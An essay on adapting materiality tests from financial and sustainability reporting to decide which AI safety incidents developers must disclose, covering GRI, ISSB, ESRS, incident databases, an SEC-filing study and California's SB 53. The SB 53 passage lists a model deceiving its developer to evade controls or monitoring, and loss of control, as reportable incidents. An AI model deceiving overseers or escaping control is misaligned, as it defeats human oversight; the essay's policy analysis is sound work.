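# Using materiality analysis from sustainability reporting to decide which AI safety incidents a developer must disclose

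## What materiality means, and what an AI incident report is

Materiality is the test of whether something is important enough that a report must include it. Accountants and securities lawyers use it to decide which facts a company must disclose to its investors. Companies that publish sustainability reports, which describe their effects on the environment and on people, use a wider version of the test. They apply it through a procedure called materiality analysis, which produces the list of matters the report will cover.

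Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have to make a similar selection among safety incidents. Their systems malfunction, users misuse them, and testers find faults that could have hurt somebody. Regulators and the public need to hear about some of these events but would gain nothing from hearing about most of them. A developer, or a regulator writing rules for developers, might be able to use materiality analysis to tell them apart. But the procedure relies on asking people what concerns them, which may not work for AI incidents because they can affect people whom nobody can ask, such as next year's users or bystanders who never learn that an AI system was involved.

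### Why a report needs a filter

The best-known argument for leaving things out of a report comes from a takeover dispute. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries, put five nominees on TSC's board, and then offered its own securities in exchange for TSC's shares. The two companies recommended the deal in a joint proxy statement, a document asking TSC's shareholders for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement had left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how good the terms were.

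In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a missing fact counts as material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would have seemed important to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. An appeals court had held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, rejected that wording because it set the bar too low. The Court's standard doesn't require proof that the fact would have changed the vote, only that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

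The Court set the higher bar because managers who fear a lawsuit over any omission will protect themselves by disclosing everything, and may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The case also shows how the Court weighs an omission against the "total mix" of information. The proxy statement left out that one of National's nominees chaired TSC's board and another chaired its executive committee, but it prominently disclosed National's 34% holding and its five of ten board seats. Given those disclosures, the Court found that reasonable minds could differ over whether the two chairmanships were important, and it sent the case back.

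A judge or jury decides what a hypothetical reasonable investor would infer from the facts, so the test does not require a survey of actual shareholders. The Court also thought it right to resolve doubts about importance in favour of the people the rule protects, partly because management controls what the statement contains. The same reasoning applies easily to AI developers, who often know of events that no outsider could have seen.

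Accountants have sometimes used a much cruder test. Ian Thomson, a professor of accounting at the University of Birmingham, recalled in FM magazine's *Sustainability reporting* (2021) that lecturers in financial reporting reduced materiality to any asset or liability above 5% of the total. Thomson also explained that to decide what is material, a company has to imagine who will rely on its report and predict how they will use it. Nobody can do that with certainty, so the profession developed standard processes to follow.

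### From investors to everyone affected

*The Materiality Dilemma*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, traces materiality to British and American case law. It links the concept's later spread to investors' new interest in environmental and social performance and to demands from other groups for an account of that performance.

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) writes standards for reporting a company's impacts on the economy, the environment and people. GRI traces its origins to the public outcry over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Bob Massie of CERES, a coalition for environmentally responsible business, and Allen White of the Tellus Institute, another non-profit, started work on a universal framework for environmental reporting, and the two organisations founded GRI in Boston in 1997. GRI published its first Guidelines in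 2000. It revised them in 2002, 2006 and 2013 and moved from guidelines to standards in 2016, according to the chronology in IAS Plus' *GRI — Global Reporting Initiative*.

The International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) instead wanted companies to explain in one concise document how they create value, and it published its Integrated Reporting Framework in 2013. In June 2021 it merged with the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which wrote disclosure standards for individual industries, to form the Value Reporting Foundation. That foundation became part of the IFRS Foundation, the home of international accounting standards, on 1 August 2022 (IAS Plus, *IFRS Foundation and Value Reporting Foundation complete consolidation*, 2022). The IFRS Foundation says two of its boards, the International Accounting Standards Board and the newer International Sustainability Standards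 Board (ISSB), now look after the framework.

GRI's procedure is the more obvious candidate for AI incidents, since it starts from harm to people and the environment, whatever that harm costs the company. In its standard on material topics, GRI (2021) sets out four steps:

1. **Understand the context.** The company draws up an overview of its activities and business relationships, and a full list of its stakeholders, meaning the individuals and groups whose interests it affects or could affect.
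2. **Identify impacts.** It looks for the actual and potential effects of its work, using sources such as audits, complaints, news reports and conversations with stakeholders and experts.
3. **Assess their significance.** It judges a harm that has happened by its severity, and a harm that might happen by its severity and likelihood together.
4. **Prioritise them for reporting.** It groups the impacts into topics, ranks the topics, and draws a line above which it will report.

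A company that reports under GRI's standards must determine its material topics, but the four steps for doing so are guidance. The company carries out the first three continuously, as part of its daily work, and the fourth in each reporting period. Under the 2021 text, in effect since January 2023, significance is the only ground for including a topic. Under GRI's earlier wording, a topic could also qualify if it substantively influenced stakeholders' assessments and decisions.

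The procedure selects topics, which fits AI incidents badly because an incident is an event. GRI's own example of a topic is "water and effluents", which might cover everything a company does to rivers and drinking water in a year. An AI developer following the steps might conclude that misuse of its models is a material topic and write several pages about its misuse policies, without deciding which of, say, forty cases of misuse that year it must describe. To use the procedure on incidents, somebody would have to apply steps three and four to each event within days of it happening.

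### Incidents, hazards and near misses

People use "AI incident" for anything from a fatal crash to an embarrassing chatbot answer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, has tried to define the term. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, and sorts events by whether harm actually occurred.

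An AI incident, in their definition, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
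- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and risks that have produced no event but could lead to an incident.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses, and the system sometimes doubles the dose for small children. If the developer finds the fault in testing, the fault is a hazard. If a nurse notices a doubled dose and throws it away, that is a near miss, which is still a hazard. If a child takes the dose and falls ill, it is an incident. If the child dies, it is a serious incident, which Perset and Aranda limit to death, serious harm to health and comparably grave damage of the other kinds. They rank an AI disaster above a serious incident and define it as one that disrupts a community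 or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using only its own resources.

The definitions are deliberately broad. They cover harm that arises before a system reaches the market, such as when a developer trains a model on material it had no right to use, and harm from uses the developer never intended. They also allow several small incidents to count together as a serious one, which a filter that looks at events one at a time could miss. Perset and Aranda describe serious incidents as "substantial, material incidents" but give no test of materiality, and they leave each jurisdiction to define seriousness.

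Public databases of AI incidents define incidents differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares the definitions. The AI Incident Database counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The AIAAIC Repository, which collects incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, counts a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The AI Incident Database would therefore count the nurse's discarded dose as an incident, the OECD would classify it as a hazard, and AIAAIC would not count it unless it became public.

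These differences affect what the databases contain. Agarwal and Nene found an AIAAIC entry about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. It does not meet the OECD's definition because it concerns the authors' ethics and the journals' screening. In May 2024 AIAAIC held 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database 657, but the totals do not measure the same thing because the definitions differ so much. Both databases depend on volunteers. Anyone may submit a report but nobody has to, and four named contributors had supplied about half of the AI Incident Database.

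The OECD runs its own monitor, which is based on news coverage. A media-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then sort the events that concern AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a figure of about 1,000 AI events a day, of which around 10 are classified as incidents or hazards (the same page elsewhere gives a daily figure of 30). Even at the higher figure, the filter discards 97% of the AI events. The monitor can only detect what journalists have already noticed, and the OECD accepts that its collection is probably a subset of what happens. The doubled dose that a developer catches in testing will rarely reach a newspaper, so the developer's own report may be the only source for such events.

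An AI incident report is an account of an AI incident that a developer, or someone else who knows of it, gives to someone outside the developer's organization. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, so the contents of a report are fairly well settled on paper, but there is much less agreement about when a developer must submit one.

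### Telling an authority and telling the public

"Disclosure" can mean a confidential report to a government body or a statement that anyone may read. A confidential report can include medical or personal information about victims, and technical details that would help an attacker if they became public. The government body can compare reports from rival companies and notice that their systems all have the same fault. It may also have the power to order a remedy. A public statement lets users stop relying on a faulty system, victims learn why they were harmed, and researchers check the developer's account.

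Companies have more reason to fear publication than confidential reporting. Publication can damage their reputation and invite lawsuits, and a developer that expects every report to become public may look less hard for near misses. Agarwal and Nene write that fear of privacy breaches may also keep people from reporting to the voluntary databases at all. A confidential channel reduces that fear, but it requires the public to trust that the authority will act.

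*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a reporting system by seven features: who receives the reports, the policy goal, the type of incident, whether the harm has materialised, how reporting is enforced, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The study draws lessons from nine cases in safety-critical industries and distinguishes systems run by agencies that regulate an industry from those run by other agencies. The features depend on one another. For example, a system meant for learning from near misses has good reason to protect the people who report them, while one meant for holding companies to account needs reports that include names.

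Materiality developed as a standard for public disclosure. The proxy statement in the TSC case went to every shareholder, and GRI reports are published. Laws on AI incidents have often started with reports to government instead. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to the state. The Supreme Court's worry about an avalanche of trivia applies to readers with little time. An agency with staff and software to sort reports can take many more of them, including near misses, before the important ones get lost. So there is no reason to expect one threshold to suit both audiences, and an event may well warrant a report to the authority but not a public announcement.

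Other countries are sometimes a third audience that needs to know about an incident, because it may call for action there too. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when a government should escalate an incident internationally, so they proposed a framework in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

### How far anyone has proposed the transfer

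Several writers have suggested including AI in sustainability reporting, often under the label ESG (environmental, social and governance). The nearest precedent is CIGI's *AI-Related Risk* (2023), in which Mardi Witzel and Niraj Bhargava urged the ISSB to include AI in its global standards. They built on James Brusseau's proposed model for rating companies on the human impact of their AI and Henrik Skaug Sætra's protocol for disclosing the ESG effects of AI.

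Witzel and Bhargava consider only financial materiality, under which a matter counts if it could influence investors' decisions. Their leading example is from February 2023, when Google's shares lost 9% of their value in a day, about US$100 billion, after its new chatbot Bard made a factual error. The example shows that AI failures can matter to investors, but it is weaker as a guide to safety, because a share price reflects what investors expect to lose. If a system injured people who owned no shares and brought no lawsuits, the developer's share price might hardly change.

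The proposed disclosures are mostly about management. A company would describe its policies and procedures for AI, first for the whole enterprise and then for particular uses, and would publish measures of how well both were working. The recommended threshold, or set of tiers, sorts organisations by how they use AI, so that those using only low-risk AI are spared burdensome reporting. A developer could not use it to decide whether a particular malfunction belongs in a report.

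The SASB standard for software companies, which CIGI reproduces, is a little closer to incident reporting. Under it, companies report the number of data breaches, the percentage that exposed personal information, and the number of users affected. An AI version might count malfunctions in the same way. Investors could then compare one year with the next, but the totals wouldn't describe individual events and would reach readers long after they could have acted on the information.

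No known incident-reporting regime uses GRI's procedure as its threshold. GRI's standard provides a ranking by severity, the OECD defines incidents and hazards, and CIGI argues for treating AI as a reporting matter, but there is no record of how well these would work together in practice. The combination looks weakest in how it handles stakeholders. GRI tells companies to include people who cannot articulate their views, such as future generations, and to consult credible experts where direct consultation is impossible. Such people may be nearly everyone at risk from an AI model that a developer is about to release to millions of strangers, whereas a factory also affects workers and neighbours who can speak for themselves.

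## Choosing whose interests the test protects

GRI tells companies to consider people who cannot speak for themselves because it writes its standards to show how companies affect others. Other bodies write standards for investors, and their materiality tests leave out some harms that GRI would include. A developer that promised to disclose its "material" incidents would therefore have to choose a test, and the choice could decide whether harm to a bystander counts as material.

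Under financial materiality, a matter counts if it could influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Under impact materiality, it counts if the company's effect on people, society or the environment is significant, whatever that effect costs the company. Under double materiality, a company must report a matter that passes either test.

### How each standard words its test

GRI's older materiality test, from the 2013 version of its guidelines (G4), had two parts. Sustainable Brands' *G4 Revamps Materiality While Staying True to Its Roots* quotes the test, under which a report should cover matters that reflect the organisation's significant effects on the economy, the environment and society, or that "substantively influence the assessments and decisions of stakeholders". Meeting either part was enough, so a matter could qualify because stakeholders cared about it, even if its effects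 were slight.

The current standard keeps only the part about impacts and adds an explicit mention of human rights. GRI now calls the significance of an impact "the sole criterion". Companies still consult stakeholders to learn what harm they have done and how bad it is.

Under the IIRC's framework, as quoted in the book *Integrated Reporting*, a company should disclose matters that "substantively affect" its own ability to create value. In 2013 the IIRC also described a material matter as one that could influence how providers of financial capital assess the company, and noted that a report need not try to meet every stakeholder's information needs.

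The IIRC never based its materiality test on stakeholders' concerns, and GRI no longer does. People often assume that the two share such a test, which is understandable because both used the word "substantively" and the IIRC has a principle called "stakeholder relationships". But that principle only requires a company to describe its relationships with key stakeholders and how it responds to their "legitimate needs and interests". The IFRS Foundation's *Find out how the Integrated Reporting Framework can guide you* lists better information for providers of financial capital first among the aims of integrated reporting. Another aim is accountability for human, social and natural "capitals", so a company following the framework may well discuss harm to people, but it selects what to discuss by the effect on value creation.

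The ISSB also writes for investors. Its *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information* (2023) is meant to help people decide whether to provide resources to a company. Its *Sustainability-related risks and opportunities and the disclosure of material information* (2024) explains that the information must meet two conditions. It must concern a risk or opportunity that could reasonably be expected to affect the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it must also be reasonably likely to influence the decisions of "primary users", who are existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. If an AI system's dosing error harms a child, information about the error meets these conditions only if the harm could affect the developer's finances.

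The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which EU law requires certain companies to follow, use double materiality. According to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS*, the European Commission adopted a revised version on 3 July 2026, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September. Companies must use it from the 2027 financial year and may use it for 2026. The revised general standard, *ESRS 1* (2026), from EFRAG, the association that advises the Commission on reporting standards, states that impacts "can be material exclusively from an impact perspective". A company judges harm that has happened by its severity, and a financial risk by how likely it is and how much money is at stake.

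The ESRS then add a filter for individual pieces of information. A company reports a fact about a material topic only if leaving it out could influence the decisions of investors, or of other readers such as trade unions, business partners and non-governmental organisations. EFRAG's draft allowed companies to leave out immaterial information, but under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), they "shall not" report it, with a few exceptions.

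Other parts of the revision could keep AI incidents out of a report. Companies may judge whether a whole topic is material from their business model and sector, without assessing each impact separately. They may omit some information that would seriously damage their commercial position, and a developer might argue that a detailed account of how its safeguards failed would do so. Where the standards require companies to report human rights incidents, the Commission has limited the requirement to "substantiated verified" cases.

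### Why GRI stopped counting stakeholders' concerns as a separate test

GRI (2021) explained that companies had misused its old materiality test. Its guidance had included a "materiality matrix", a chart on which companies plotted each topic by the significance of its impacts and by its influence on stakeholders. Companies often prioritised an impact only if stakeholders brought it up, so the result depended on whom they had chosen to consult. They also came to assess how a topic affected them instead of how they affected the world.

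An AI developer could easily repeat the first mistake. If it surveyed the businesses that buy its models, it would hear about outages, prices and data leaks. It would probably not hear from job applicants whom a customer's screening tool had wrongly rejected, because they aren't its customers and may not know a model was involved. The harm to applicants should still have qualified as a significant impact under the old wording, but in GRI's experience companies often didn't apply it that way.

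GRI also changed its definition of a stakeholder. The old definition included anyone whose actions could affect the company's ability to carry out its strategy, such as a powerful investor or a government, even if the company had never harmed them. The new one covers only people and groups whose interests the company affects or could affect. It still includes a user harmed by a chatbot, but excludes people who matter only because they can help or hurt the company.

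In GRI's public consultation, one respondent supported "the move from stakeholder-led materiality assessments" towards a broader base of evidence. Another worried that companies might censor themselves by leaving out topics their stakeholders wanted to read about.

That worry also applies to AI incidents. Under the old test, outside researchers who were alarmed by a near miss could argue that their concern was itself a reason to report it. Now the developer can listen to them, conclude that the impact was small and leave it out. The developer also holds most of the evidence about how big the impact was. But the new test works much better for people whom nobody can consult, because a serious harm counts even if no one complains about it. For safety incidents this is probably a good trade, provided someone outside the company can check its judgement.

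### One event under every test

A case from Turkey shows how far the tests diverge. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) dates the case to November 2024 and treats it as an AI incident because changes to Google's search algorithms threatened the revenue of independent news outlets and, with it, press freedom.

They put the loss of traffic at 60–80%. That figure appears to come from one of the affected outlets, since Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Google accused of censoring independent media outlets in Turkey* traces it to a social media post by Bahadır Özgür, a journalist at the news site Gazete Duvar. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish news outlets hit by Google algorithm change amid legal action* reports that the broadcaster Halk TV, which started legal proceedings, claimed that many outlets had lost 90% of their traffic and dated the trouble to August. The outlets'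 joint appeal, Duvar English's *An open letter to protest Google's ‘destructive’ algorithm for independent news outlets*, describes one drop that began in October and lasted about a month, and another at the end of January 2025.

Hayatsever and Erkoyun (2025), in *Turkey's independent news websites face closure risk after Google changes*, reported that Turkey's independent news sites depend heavily on revenue from Google because private companies are reluctant to advertise on them. They also cited an estimate by Reporters Without Borders that some 90% of Turkey's media is under government influence. On 12 March 2025 Gazete Duvar announced that it was closing, and blamed both Google's changes and inflation. A Google spokesperson said the company would never manipulate search results to promote or disadvantage a viewpoint, but a change made for ordinary commercial reasons could have harmed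 these sites just as much.

The table applies each test to the case. The results are an illustration, and no standard-setter has ruled on it.

| Test | A matter counts if | Result for the Turkish case |
|---|---|---|
| GRI before 2021 | its impact is significant, or it influences stakeholders' assessments and decisions | Material, if the company asked the outlets or looked at the harm |
| GRI since 2021 | it is among the company's most significant impacts | Severe enough to be a candidate, but the company sets the cut-off |
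| IIRC framework | it substantively affects the company's ability to create value | Probably not material |
| IFRS S1 | it could affect the company's finances and influence investors' or lenders' decisions | Not material without a large fine or lawsuit |
| US securities law | a reasonable investor would consider it important | Not material without a large fine or lawsuit |
| Revised ESRS | it passes either an impact test or a financial test | Probably material as an impact |

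Under GRI's current test, the harm looks serious on every measure. It affected a human right, it reached many outlets and their readers, and a newspaper that has closed is hard to bring back. But GRI tells companies to rank their impacts against one another, and lets each company decide how far down the list to report. Harm to one country's independent press might rank too low to be reported at a company with billions of users, while the same harm would rank first at a small search engine that had caused it.

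The investor tests give a different result because the lost revenue belonged to the Turkish outlets. Google's own finances would suffer only if somebody made it pay, which was possible. Duvar English's *Google restrictions threaten independent media in Turkey, spark backlash* reports that an opposition politician raised the matter in parliament on 18 November, and Daily Sabah (2024) reported a minister's statement that the government could take it to the Competition Authority. Even then, investors would need to know about a penalty only if it were large relative to the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

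The ESRS seem to favour disclosure most, since a company cannot dismiss a severe impact by showing that it cost the company little. But a company that disputed the harm, as Google disputed the allegations of bias, could argue that the case was not "substantiated" and leave it out of any count of human rights incidents. The company would still have to decide whether its effects on the press were a material topic.

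### What companies told investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings and can be held liable for misleading investors. The filings therefore show how a financial test works in practice. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

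The study covers 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. It also covers 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. Two language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the main model.

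For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could then check whether the company had disclosed the incident's risk type in its filings before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular filing. The company disclosed the risk type neither before nor after in 950 incidents (50%), both times in 845, only after in 99, and only before in seven.

The method counts very general warnings as disclosure. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, also in November 2024, the incident counted as disclosed because Alphabet's annual report had listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI. The Turkish case did not count because Alphabet's reports of January 2024 and February 2025 warned that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society" but did not mention damage to the public's sources of information.

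The results depend heavily on the kind of harm:

- **System failures**, in which a system malfunctions, makes errors or comes under attack. Companies disclosed the risk type in 67% of 796 incidents.
- **Social system harms**, which damage the supply of reliable information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies disclosed the risk type in 2% of 169 incidents, and in none of the 65 that harmed the information ecosystem.

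Disclosure also varied with who was harmed. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole.

Companies that mention many risks will match more incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, but they actually disclosed 1%. The results also depend on how finely the risks are sorted. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. The researchers argue that the broad categories are too generous, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would then count as a warning about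 damage to the news media.

Disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies missed 99% of social system harms before 2024 and have missed 96% since.

More disclosure has not meant more information about particular events. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Where a company had already disclosed the risk, it usually left the wording unchanged after the incident or made unrelated changes. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two works for the view that AI risk disclosures are widespread but often generic. One is *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), Bart Jaworski and Andrew Sutton's study of UK annual reports.

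Filings also tend to present the company as the victim. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 383 incidents that involved safety failures and limitations of AI systems and for which a company had disclosed the type of risk. For 245 of these incidents, the relevant passages described harm only to the company, through fines, lawsuits, lost revenue or damage to its reputation.

The study's largest gap is that it leaves out private companies, which do not file with the SEC. These include Anthropic, TikTok, X and OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results describe them much better than they describe the developers that new incident-reporting laws are meant to cover. Deliberate misuse is also under-represented. It makes up 43% of all incidents but only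 8% of the matched ones, often because the records do not name a company that provided or deployed the system.

The figures have other limits. The incident databases rely on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. The language models may have misread some incidents or passages. A match shows only that a company mentioned a kind of risk, not that it described the incident well. A missing risk type does not prove that a company broke the law, since the harm may have been immaterial to its investors.

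### The case for a financial test

The main argument for financial materiality is that harm to others eventually costs the company money. Victims sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave. Investors who want to protect their money will then press the company to prevent the harm, so a separate test for impacts adds little. GRI partly agrees. It expects that "most, if not all" of the impacts companies identify will become financially material in time, but it forbids companies to drop a topic because it is not financially material yet.

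For example, in early 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement of a privacy case against Facebook, and that November its parent company, Meta, switched off face recognition on the site. There is also some evidence that financial filings can make people safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in such filings.

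Supporters also argue that investors need short reports. The Supreme Court made this point when it warned of an avalanche of trivial information, and the Commission had a similar aim when it barred companies from reporting immaterial facts under the ESRS. Under a financial test, a company can decide what to leave out by comparing incidents in terms of money. Impact materiality has no common unit, so a company has to use judgement to compare a wrongful arrest with a polluted river.

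The 1,901 incidents only partly support the first argument. Disclosure is highest for system failures, which tend to cost the company directly. It is lower for discrimination and privacy violations, where companies disclosed the risk type in fewer than half of cases even though victims can complain or sue. It is almost absent for harms spread across the public, where hardly anyone has a claim. One would expect this pattern if companies disclosed harms only when somebody could make them pay.

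Fraud fits the pattern too. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of incidents involving scams and targeted manipulation, such as deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear the loss, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

A test based on investors' interests can also leave out serious injuries when the company is large. In December 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single accident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon. That test may suit investors, but using it for safety incidents would require the least disclosure from the developers with the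 most users.

Lawsuits and investigations often take years, but an incident report is most useful while other people can still avoid the same harm. Gazete Duvar, for example, closed less than six months after the first drop in traffic that the outlets described. Companies also don't seem to learn much from their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when companies in general started writing about AI.

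A defender of financial materiality could argue that the test is sound but companies apply it badly. The study cannot rule this out, because the researchers observed disclosures but not costs. Some of the missing harms may have been expensive, in which case the remedy is to enforce the existing rules. Allmendinger and colleagues think it more likely that social system harms never became costly, given how differently companies treat discrimination and privacy. Either way, victims would not learn about these harms from the filings.

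Another reply, which Allmendinger and colleagues suggest as an alternative to impact materiality, is to fine companies for social system harms. Those harms would then become financial risks and should start to appear in filings. The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. But an authority has to learn about a harm before it can punish it, and incident reporting is supposed to provide that information. Fines would therefore work better alongside an impact test than in place of one.

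The argument from brevity is sound, but it is not a reason to favour investors in particular. A company can keep a report short by ranking harms and describing only the worst. Brevity also matters less when the reader is an agency that wants individual incident reports, or when a company files a separate notice for each serious event, as some researchers have proposed for the SEC.

The case for impact materiality rests on what the test is meant to cover, and there is little evidence of how companies apply it in practice. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an early study of European sustainability reports in which companies were less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. Communities are also the group with the weakest ties to a company, so the bias that GRI tried to remove may have survived the change of wording. The researchers propose checking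 European reports against the same AI incidents to see whether social system harms appear there, but nobody has yet done so.

### Applying the existing tests to AI

The Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), published as a draft in July, is the most direct attempt so far to bring AI into these standards. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its draft helps companies decide what to say about AI in their financial and sustainability reports, and covers governance, strategy, impact and risk management, and metrics.

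Partnership on AI reviewed the main standards and found that none of them has a topic devoted to AI. Under the ESRS, a company that considers AI material must therefore write its own disclosures or fit AI into an existing topic such as its workforce. GRI's standards would require much the same. Under the ISSB's standards, AI would appear as a financial risk or opportunity. Two developers could follow the same standard correctly and still describe similar incidents in ways that readers could not compare.

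Under the draft, companies are to use whatever definition of materiality applies in their jurisdiction or in the standard they have chosen. In the Turkish case, a company reporting only to US investors could therefore leave the event out, while a company reporting under the ESRS might have to include it, and both would be following the recommendations.

Partnership on AI also defines impact materiality differently from GRI. Its definition covers information that the main readers of sustainability reports, such as civil society groups, governments and academics, would consider material, while GRI's is based on the harm itself. A company using the reader-based definition could overlook harm to a group that no organisation follows closely. Elsewhere the draft suggests that companies rank impacts by how grave and widespread they are and whether people can recover from them, which is closer to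 GRI's approach. A company could reach different answers depending on which passage it relied on.

The draft's guidance on incidents consists mostly of questions. Companies should consider what incident-reporting and grievance mechanisms they have, and might use incident reports as a measure of safety. They should also consider "what thresholds trigger Board attention, executive intervention, or public disclosure". Partnership on AI sets no threshold of its own. A developer could answer that its safety committee decides case by case, and readers would still not know which incidents the committee had withheld.

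An annex to the draft rates how much different audiences use each kind of report. Partnership on AI expects regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers to be the main users of incident reports, with only limited use by investors and civil society groups. Regulators, insurers and investors are main users of SEC filings, while business customers and safety researchers make little use of them. A developer that took its incident threshold from financial reporting would therefore be using one designed for investors, whom Partnership on AI expects to make only limited use of incident reports. GRI's current test partly avoids this problem because the severity of a harm does not depend on who reads about it.

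## Checking what the law already requires

Partnership on AI's draft lets each company set its own incident threshold, but several legislatures have already set one in law. If a law gives a developer three days to report an event, the developer must report it even if none of its stakeholders is worried and the event ranks low among its impacts. A developer therefore has to check its legal duties first, and can then use materiality analysis to help decide whether to disclose events that the law doesn't cover.

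Reporting laws are meant to alert regulators to dangers they have never heard of, which *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law think tank LawAI, calls "unknown unknowns". To comply with such a law, a developer needs to know which events count, how soon it must report them, who receives the report, and whether any of it becomes public. Developers will find few such rules in much of the world. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

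### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that have trained or started to train a "frontier model" to report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them mention a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its developer's control over it.

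| Kind of incident | What must have happened for it to count |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

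A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
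- evaded the control of its developer or user.

LawAI concludes that all the categories except deception require physical harm to have already occurred. This is nearly right, but the statute also counts intangible property, so an attack that destroyed $1 billion worth of data might qualify without hurting anyone. It does not count a fall in the value of shares, so the $100 billion that Google's investors lost after Bard's mistake would not have counted.

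SB 53's definition leaves out many serious harms. If the hospital system that doubles doses for small children ran on a frontier model and a child died, the developer would probably have nothing to report. Nobody tampered with the weights, one death is far below the catastrophic level, and a wrong dose is not clearly a "loss of control", which the statute does not define.

SB 53 does not define "material" either, although the word appears throughout the statute. A developer whose model has deceived it must therefore decide for itself whether the episode shows a "materially increased" risk. US securities law at least judges materiality from the viewpoint of a reasonable shareholder, but SB 53 does not specify whose viewpoint to use. LawAI doubts that a developer can make this judgement with confidence.

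SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers tampering with or stealing weights if it damages property. An employee whose job is to manage that risk can therefore qualify for protection, even though the company must report the theft only if it injures someone or meets another part of the narrower reporting definition.

A report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend it later but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

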